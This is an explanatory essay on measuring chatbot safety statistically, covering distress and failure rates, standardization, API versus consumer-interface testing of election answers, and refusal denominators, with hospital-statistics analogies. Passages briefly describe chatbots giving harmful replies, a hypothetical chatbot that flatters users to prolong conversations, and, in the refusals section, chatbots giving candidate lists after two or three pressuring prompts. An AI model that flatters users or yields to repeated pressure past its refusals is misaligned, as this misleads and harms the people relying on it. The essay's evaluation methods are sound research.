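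*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to the related problem that the few users who rate a chatbot's answers may not be typical. But its reproducible tests use UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated ratings. No one seems to have published a multilevel model of a chatbot's failures poststratified to real traffic. A company could have done this privately, since it would already have the failures, the usage shares and the previous model's rates.

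## Chatbot companies' published rates of users in distress

Estimating how often a chatbot fails vulnerable people requires knowing how many of its users are in distress and how often it responds badly to them. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the first but no matching figures for the second.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of problem, including "emotional reliance", which means signs that a user is exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The post also reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines.

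| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs, per 100,000 active in a week | 70 | 150 | 150 |
| Messages showing signs, per 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Fall in poor replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Poor replies on a difficult test, before and after | 73%, 8% | 23%, 9% | 50%, 3% |

Platformer applied the shares to 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so their sum counts some people twice. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With 900 million users, the October shares would imply 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the shares may have changed as new people joined.

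The reported rate of emotional reliance depends on whether a company counts users or messages. From the same data, it could truthfully report 150 per 100,000 users or 30 per 100,000 messages. If the average user sends 30 messages a week (an invented figure), affected users each send an average of about 6 that show signs of reliance.

For suicide, the two rows also use different definitions. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other would therefore be meaningless.

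The rate also depends on the period it covers. A weekly rate of 150 per 100,000 users would still be 150 over a year if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but 7,800 if they were different people each week.

All these figures come from an automated detector. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. If the detector misses half of the users at risk, and 20 per cent of the users it flags are false alarms, then a published rate of 150 per 100,000 implies a true rate of 150 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 240 per 100,000. If 60 per cent are false alarms, the true rate is 120.

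### Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's teen report

Anthropic has published detailed test results for suicide and self-harm, but they don't show how many Claude users are in distress. A classifier on Claude.ai displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, so a count of banners would include people writing fiction. Anthropic also requires users to be at least 18, whereas ChatGPT has a version for teenagers, so Anthropic and OpenAI would be measuring different populations even if they used identical detectors.

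An earlier study by Anthropic used about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts in April 2025. It counted conversations instead of users and sorted them by purpose, such as counselling or companionship. Purpose doesn't reliably indicate distress, since people can seek career coaching without being in distress or mention distress while asking for help with homework. In a pilot on WildChat, Anthropic found that many conversations in the first sample were requests for written content, and it changed its definition to exclude them. A company that included them would report a higher rate for the same conversations.

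OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. The main figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) are that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 per cent chat for more than three hours without a break. Neither figure measures the rate of distress, and short use doesn't rule it out, since a teenager in crisis may need only five minutes to ask a dangerous question.

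Alerts to parents may miss many cases. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If that is right, a count of alerts would mostly leave out people who raise these subjects for the first time.

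### Separating distress from failure

People in distress are one stratum of a chatbot's users. If a is the share of all replies that go to them and f is the share of those replies that fail, they add F = a × f to the overall failure rate. As with chatbots A and B, F can be higher for the product that fails distressed people less often, because a larger share of its replies go to them.

OpenAI's October figures include the share of users in distress (a), but only the change in the share of replies that fail (f). A 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 20 per cent of replies to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

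The difficult tests can't supply the missing rate of bad replies in real traffic, because OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI warns that the tests' error rates do not represent average traffic. The relative improvement also depends on the prompts. Poor replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89 per cent on the test but by 65 per cent in real traffic.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate varied tenfold with the choice of prompts. The model responded badly to 1.4 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 14 per cent of longer simulated conversations. In a third test, it continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, and it failed to respond appropriately in 9 per cent of them. None of these figures is the failure rate for distressed people who use Claude.ai, and Anthropic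 ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude has on its website.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the same ChatGPT replies agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two companies with different clinicians could therefore report different failure rates for replies of equal quality.

The later study by Williams and colleagues provides F. Harmful replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. Dividing the 5.6 by OpenAI's 50 suicidal messages per 100,000 doesn't give the share of those messages that got a harmful reply, because the 5.6 covers only Thinking models and users who share their data, and the two figures come from different dates and use different definitions. A harmful reply about self-harm can also go to someone who isn't in distress, such as a user asking for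 a story.

It is also hard to explain why F changes without knowing a. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of replies that broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Either more users were attached to ChatGPT or the new model responded to them worse. When GPT-5.2's conversations were replayed with GPT-5.4, the rate was only 10.6, which suggests that the users had changed. But a change in the conversations could explain a factor of at most about 2.5, and the replay's forecast was three times too low, so the replay software must have caused some of the error. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of conversations with signs of attachment for each model, although a chatbot can itself cause the attachment that appears in its later conversations.

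### What comparable records would contain

To compare chatbots, companies would need to count the same unit, such as conversations, over the same weeks. They would also need to define each stratum in writing and report figures for adults and teenagers separately. They could use different detectors if each company tested its own on the same set of clinician-labelled conversations and published the numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

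For each stratum, a company would then report how many conversations it had, how many it graded and how many of those contained a failure. With these numbers anyone could apply direct standardization. In the earlier example, chatbot A had a crude rate of 21.8 per 100,000 and chatbot B 6.96, although A was safer in both strata. If they have equal traffic, 5.5 per cent of their pooled conversations are sensitive, and the rates on that mix are

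A: 0.945 × 2 + 0.055 × 200 = 12.9

B: 0.945 × 4 + 0.055 × 300 = 20.3

The comparison now correctly favours A, as it would with any mix applied to both companies. But a precise comparison needs a lot of data. If each company graded a random million conversations, B's sample would include only 10,000 sensitive ones, with about 30 failures. The difference of 7.4 would have a standard error of about 3.2, so it would only just be statistically significant. Grading more of B's sensitive conversations would reduce that error most.

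### How indirect standardization can reverse a ranking

Indirect standardization needs only each company's total failures and its mix of conversations, but it can rank the safer product lower. In the Dutch example, it gave different scores to two equally good hospitals. Here it ranks two chatbots in the wrong order:

| | Reference | Product C | Product D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 ordinary conversations | 4 | 8 | 9 |
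| Failures per 100,000 sensitive conversations | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Sensitive share of conversations | | 1% | 20% |
| Observed failures per 100,000 | | 8.42 | 19.2 |
| Expected failures per 100,000 | | 4.96 | 23.2 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | 1.70 | 0.83 |

C fails less often than D in both kinds of conversation, yet after the adjustment C appears to have 70 per cent more failures than expected and D 17 per cent fewer. The crude rates happen to rank the two products correctly, so the adjustment made the comparison worse.

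C and D both do worse than the reference in ordinary conversations and better in sensitive ones. Ordinary conversations account for 80 per cent of C's expected failures but only 14 per cent of D's, so C's ratio mostly reflects its worse results in ordinary conversations, while D's mostly reflects its better results in sensitive ones. If 10.5 per cent of each product's conversations were sensitive, C would have 12.4 failures per 100,000 and D would have 14.4.

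Yule warned that each ratio is sound only as a comparison with the reference. But if one of the two companies publishes its stratum rates, a regulator can use those as the reference. At D's rates, C's conversations would produce 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 60 = 9.51 failures per 100,000. C's actual rate is 8.42, and the ratio of 0.89 correctly shows that C is safer. The regulator needs only C's total rate and its mix of conversations from C, but both companies must label conversations as sensitive in the same way.

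### Giving every model the same prompts

Testers can avoid the problem by sending the same prompts to every model, as in OpenAI's replays, which standardizes the comparison directly. Sheahan and Carroll sent the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way.

Using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the judge flags 500 of one model's replies and 400 of the other's. With separate samples of prompts, the difference of 100 would have a standard error of about 29. With shared prompts, if both models fail on 350 of them, only the other 200 failures contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about 14.

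However, the ranking applies to WildChat's mix of queries, which contains very little distress. Self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of WildChat queries in the figures that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues used, so 10,000 prompts would include about five on self-harm. About 300 would be only a greeting, based on a rate of about 3 per cent in the WildChat sample. A model could therefore handle suicidal users badly and still rank first. Testing how well models handle these users would take a separate sample with many more such conversations.

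The companies' models were tested through their APIs, so the results also leave out safeguards in the consumer apps, such as Claude.ai's crisis banner. Where a prompt included earlier replies, they came from OpenAI's older models. OpenAI's newer models might continue these conversations more easily than its rivals' models, though most of the sampled conversations were short.

The most obvious weakness is that the judge was an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge may have been "marking its own homework". Companies define acceptable content differently, so Sheahan and Carroll did not apply OpenAI's internal rules to its competitors. But an OpenAI model may apply much the same rules when left to decide what is acceptable. The judging was blind to which model had written each reply, but it could still have favored replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

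Repeating the grading with another judge, o3, changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge. The repeat is a poor test for favouritism, though, because o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

A comparison with Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, is better evidence. Petri uses an AI model to act out risky conversations with the model under test. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. If either company's tool had strongly favoured its own models, the rankings should have disagreed more. Part of the agreement may come from a trend over time that both rankings share. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common problems, such as poor handling of uncertainty, rather than rare and dangerous failures.

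A more convincing check would use one judge from each of the four companies and have people label a sample of the replies. If a company's models ranked higher with its own judge than with the other three, the difference would estimate the favouritism.

### Incident counts without denominators

Two state laws will require AI companies to report more incidents, but not how many users or conversations a system had, which is needed to calculate rates. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Each report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar information. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so a harmful reply to one suicidal user would not normally qualify.

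California's SB 243, as signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report how many users they have.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the same problem in reports of driverless-car crashes. A system that serves more people has more chances to produce an incident, so its incident count partly reflects how many people it serves. Companies also differ in how much they know about their own incidents, and several reports may describe the same one. Such reports are useful for noticing new dangers, but they can't be used to rank products.

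A count of crisis referrals is especially hard to interpret because a referral is usually the right response. Take two invented companies:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 20 million |
| Users referred to crisis services | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Referrals per 100,000 users | 150 | 300 |
| Users who needed a referral | 600,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of them who got one | 50% | 75% |

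X looks worse on the raw count and Y looks worse per user, but only the last two rows show that Y does better at referring the people who need it. To fill in those rows, a company would need people to check a sample of the conversations that did not lead to a referral and look for suicidal users whom its safeguards missed.

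## A test of seven chatbots on voting questions, and which differences to adjust for

Outsiders without access to a company's records can test its chatbot with their own questions, but they have to choose which version of the product to test. That choice caused a dispute just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR article, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Part of the evidence came from a test done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did badly on it, and the company replied that the test might have missed some of its safeguards.

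### The test and its error rates

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), a summary of the nonprofit's second interim report by its founder, describes the test's design. A consultancy, Dewey Digital, collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. Their exact wording came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble search queries, which may be shorter and less personal than what people ask a chatbot.

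In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate facts. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About voting, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

The overall 13.9 per cent is an average over seven products that people don't use equally. If each product supplied a seventh of the test answers, the four without published rates must have averaged about 7 per cent. As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of voters' questions went to ChatGPT, 2 per cent each to Claude and Copilot, and the rest to the other four. About 10 per cent of the answers voters received would then be wrong.

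The error rates also depend on how often a product answers. For a set of questions asked in both languages, Gardner reports a refusal, an error message or no answer 14 per cent of the time in English and 32 per cent in Spanish. If 14 per cent of the answers given were wrong in each language, English speakers would receive 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and Spanish speakers fewer than 10, only because Spanish speakers received fewer answers.

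### Whether the interface is part of the product

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, gives both sides of the dispute. Anthropic said the testers had done part of their research through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal check.

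The strength of that check depends on how many answers the testers compared. If Claude was wrong a third of the time and they compared 100 answers from each interface, the difference in error rates would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and they could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points. They would need about 700 answers from each interface to rule out a gap of more than 5 points, or fewer if both interfaces received the same questions.

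Anthropic has good reason to say that its consumer product differs from the API. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions on political neutrality that apply to every conversation on Claude.ai, and a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT also now displays registration rules and deadlines that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A tester who sent a voting question to OpenAI's model through the API might not see them.

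Official data or a web search can correct the answer itself, which matters because a model's training data may predate a change in the rules. In Anthropic's tests on midterm questions, two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time, so they still answered some questions from memory. A banner leaves the answer unchanged, so a grader who reads only the text would record the same wrong deadline with or without it, though a voter who followed the banner's link might still register in time.

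*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine benchmarks and found that all seven were less accurate through the chat interface than through the API, by 3.4 per cent on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was larger than the average difference between two successive versions of OpenAI's Instant model. The systems' rankings on the two interfaces had a correlation of 0.52, but with only seven systems, this estimate is too imprecise to show how well rankings carry over. The benchmarks didn't measure election safeguards, but the results mean that nobody can assume an API test makes a product look worse than it is.

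A second election test has the same limitation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), a study for the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on 15 ordinary voter questions in each of ten states. In English, GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64 per cent. With 150 questions per model, chance can't explain a gap of 25 points. This supports the nonprofit's finding that ChatGPT did better than Claude, but both of these models answered through an API, and people on Claude.ai may have seen different answers. Meta's model had no comparable API, so the researchers questioned it by hand in its consumer app, and they warn against comparing its 61 per cent directly with the other scores.

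The argument over whether tests through developer interfaces reflect what users see is older than these products. In 2024 a group of election officials and other experts tested five models through such interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers could differ from those on the chatbots' websites, but defended using the interfaces because other services are built on them. According to Fortune (2024), a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't match what a typical user sees.

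Both positions are right, for different purposes. Testing every model through its API adjusts for the differences between the companies' websites and apps. A county building its own voter helpline on one of the models should make that adjustment, because its callers won't see Claude.ai's banner. A newspaper telling voters which chatbot to trust should not adjust, because the banner, the search settings and the official data are part of what voters get.

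### Confounders, mediators and over-adjustment

Age is a confounder if one chatbot happens to have older users and older people ask harder questions about postal voting. The chatbot's higher error rate may then reflect its users. A mediator is a step through which a product has its effect. Web search is a mediator because a company that turns it on by default prevents some outdated answers. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect that the comparison should measure, which is called over-adjustment.

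Whether to adjust also depends on whether the analyst wants to compare how well the products would do with the same users or measure how much harm each product does among its own users.

| Difference between products | Comparison with the same users | Harm among each product's own users |
|---|---|---|
| Age and needs that users bring | Adjust | Don't adjust |
| Age checks, marketing and price | Adjust for the users they attract or exclude | Don't adjust |
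| Refusals | Don't adjust | Don't adjust |
| Default settings | Don't adjust, unless comparing the models alone | Don't adjust |

It is hard to decide whether to adjust for the effects of age checks, marketing and price, because the developer chooses them but they change who uses the chatbot. An effective age check lowers a chatbot's failure rate by keeping out children. Adjusting for age removes that benefit, which is right for a parent who wants to know which chatbot would treat their 15-year-old better, but wrong for a regulator who wants to know which company harms fewer children. Waymo's choice of streets raises the same problem. A high price may also exclude vulnerable people, though a company that set the price for profit deserves less credit for that.

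Some characteristics, such as conversation length, can be partly a confounder and partly a mediator. Suppose two chatbots both have 10 failures per 100,000 short conversations and 200 per 100,000 long ones. Long conversations make up 10 per cent of the first chatbot's use and 30 per cent of the second's, so their crude rates are 29 and 67 per 100,000. Adjusting for length makes the rates equal. That is correct if the second chatbot's users arrived with longer problems. But if the second chatbot flatters people to keep them talking, the adjustment removes a difference of 38 failures per 100,000 that its design caused. The data fit both explanations. Randomly assigning new users between the chatbots would distinguish between the explanations, because the two groups would start with similar problems.

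Harm among a product's own users can also change while the product stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If users asked how to vote in a fifth of those conversations and a third of the answers were wrong, wrong answers would have risen from 34 to at least 333 per 100,000 conversations.

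### Harm per answer and harm per request

Refusals are the clearest example of how adjusting for a mediator can mislead. Suppose two products, G and H, each receive the same 10,000 risky requests. G answers 1,000 of them, and 5 per cent of its answers cause harm. H answers all of them, and 2 per cent of its answers cause harm.

| | Product G | Product H |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
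| Answers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 200 |
| Harm per answer | 5% | 2% |
| Harm per request | 0.5% | 2% |

G looks two and a half times as dangerous per answer, but it is only a quarter as dangerous per request. Dividing by answers leaves out the 9,000 requests that G refused, even though refusing them is the main way it prevents harm.

G's answers may be no worse than H's. Perhaps G answers only the requests where refusing would also be dangerous, such as questions from people who have already taken an overdose. If H's answers to those same 1,000 requests did harm 8 per cent of the time, G would be better at answering them too. H's average would be 2 per cent only because the other 9,000 requests were easier. To compare the quality of answers, a tester should therefore use requests that both products answered.

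A count of refusals can exaggerate how much protection the refusals give. In NPR's own test, according to Bot Mutiny, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to some of the imaginary voters. If a fifth of G's refused users got an answer by asking again, and 5 per cent of those answers did harm, G's total would rise from 50 to 140.

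Refused users can also go elsewhere. If all 9,000 took their requests to H and 2 per cent of the answers did harm, there would be 180 harmful answers on top of G's 50, for a total of 230. That is more than if everyone had used H from the start. G reduces the total only if fewer than about 83 per cent of its refused users switch to H. The rate per request also does not account for the downside of refusing legitimate requests, although many of the 9,000 people may have had a good reason to ask. A tester should report both the harm and the number of legitimate requests each product refused.

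### Medicare's dispute over hospital size and poverty

American hospital statisticians have argued about similar choices for more than a decade. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, published death rates for individual hospitals on the Hospital Compare website. The model behind these rates used partial pooling, which pulled small hospitals' estimates towards the national average.

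However, small hospitals tend to have higher death rates. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber and colleagues analysed 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at hospitals with few such patients, and that adding each hospital's number of these patients to the model improved its predictions.

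The objection is that a hospital's size is not a characteristic of its patients. If small hospitals give worse care because their staff get less practice, adjusting for size excuses the worse care. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a 2012 white paper by Ash, Fienberg and colleagues for an American committee of statistical societies, distinguished two uses of hospital characteristics such as size. Size should not affect a hospital's expected number of deaths, because every hospital should face the same standard. But it can reasonably affect the average towards which the model pulls a hospital's estimate.

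To see why the distinction matters, suppose that 15 per cent of heart attack patients die nationally, but 20 per cent die at small hospitals with similar patients. At one small hospital, three of 20 patients die, or 15 per cent, and the model gives that hospital's own data a weight of 0.2.

| How the model uses size | Estimated death rate | Expected death rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
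| Only to choose the average for pooling | 19% | 15% | 1.27 |
| For pooling and for expected deaths | 19% | 20% | 0.95 |

The last row makes the hospital look better than average by comparing it only with other small hospitals. The middle row gives a patient the best guess of the risk there, if small hospitals vary as little as the model assumes. But it gives this hospital a poor score mainly because of its size, even though the hospital's own record is exactly average.

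George, Ročková and colleagues, including Silber, took the patient's side in 2017 in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*. They used data held out from fitting to test whether each model's predictions gave correct general advice, such as whether larger hospitals are safer. The predictions became accurate only after the researchers added hospital characteristics to the models, including size, nursing staff and the ability to perform heart procedures. They also found that indirect standardization made small hospitals' death rates look too low, and recommended direct standardization instead.

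A separate dispute was about whether to adjust for poverty. In 2012 Medicare began to cut payments to hospitals whose patients too often returned within 30 days. Its model adjusted for age and illness but not for income. Hospitals in poor areas said this punished them for problems outside their control, such as patients who couldn't afford medicine or had no one to look after them. Medicare's defenders replied that adjusting for poverty would accept worse care for poor people and hide it. In 2016 Congress required Medicare to set each hospital's penalty by comparing it with hospitals that treated a similar share of poor patients.

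Both sides can be partly right, because poor patients may do worse within every hospital and also go to worse hospitals. In the next invented example, two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients.

| | Hospital J | Hospital K |
|---|---|---|
| Poor patients who return | 14% | 20% |
| Other patients who return | 12% | 18% |
| Poor patients' share | 20% | 80% |
| All patients who return | 12.4% | 19.6% |
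| Ratio with no adjustment | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Ratio using the gap within hospitals | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| Ratio using the overall gap | 0.87 | 1.11 |

Within each hospital, poor patients return 2 percentage points more often than others. Across both hospitals together, the gap is 5.6 points because most poor patients go to K. Using the overall gap to calculate expected returns treats part of K's worse care as an effect of poverty. K's ratio of actual to expected returns is then only 1.28 times J's, although any given patient is 1.43 to 1.5 times as likely to return from K. With the 2-point gap, K's ratio is 1.47 times J's, which is within that range.

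An analyst who adjusts chatbots' failure rates for age could make the same mistake. If teenagers mostly use the worst chatbot, their overall failure rate will partly reflect that chatbot's higher failure rate. To estimate how much riskier teenagers' conversations are, the analyst should compare the failure rates of teenagers and adults who use the same chatbot.

### Reporting several adjusted results

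Different readers need different comparisons, so a tester can publish the result under several sets of adjustments and state which question readers can answer with each one. Suppose that product P has an age check, so teenagers send only 2 per cent of its requests. Product Q advertises to students, and teenagers send 10 per cent of its requests. P has 100 failures per 100,000 requests from teenagers and 10 per 100,000 from adults. The rates for Q are 80 and 8, but Q answers only half of all requests, compared with 95 per cent for P.

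| Adjustment | P | Q | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 15.2 | Failures per 100,000 requests from the product's own users |
| Age, with 6% from teenagers | 15.4 | 12.3 | Failures per 100,000 requests from the same mix of users |
| Age and refusals | 16.2 | 24.6 | Failures per 100,000 answers with the same mix of users |

P does better in the first row because of its age check. Q does better in the second because it refuses so much, but P is ahead again when refusals are left out of the denominator. A company that could choose a row after seeing the results would choose the one that favoured it, so testers should name the sets of adjustments, and the one that matters most for their purpose, before collecting any data.

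The most useful follow-up would be to send the same voting questions to each model through the API without web search, through the API with search, and through the consumer website. Comparing the results would show how much search and the website's other features contribute. The testers could also record separately whether a banner or official data appeared beside a wrong answer. Gardner planned a final report with more than 300,000 answers and a full methodology, but a few hundred matched questions per product would be enough to detect a large difference between the API and the website.
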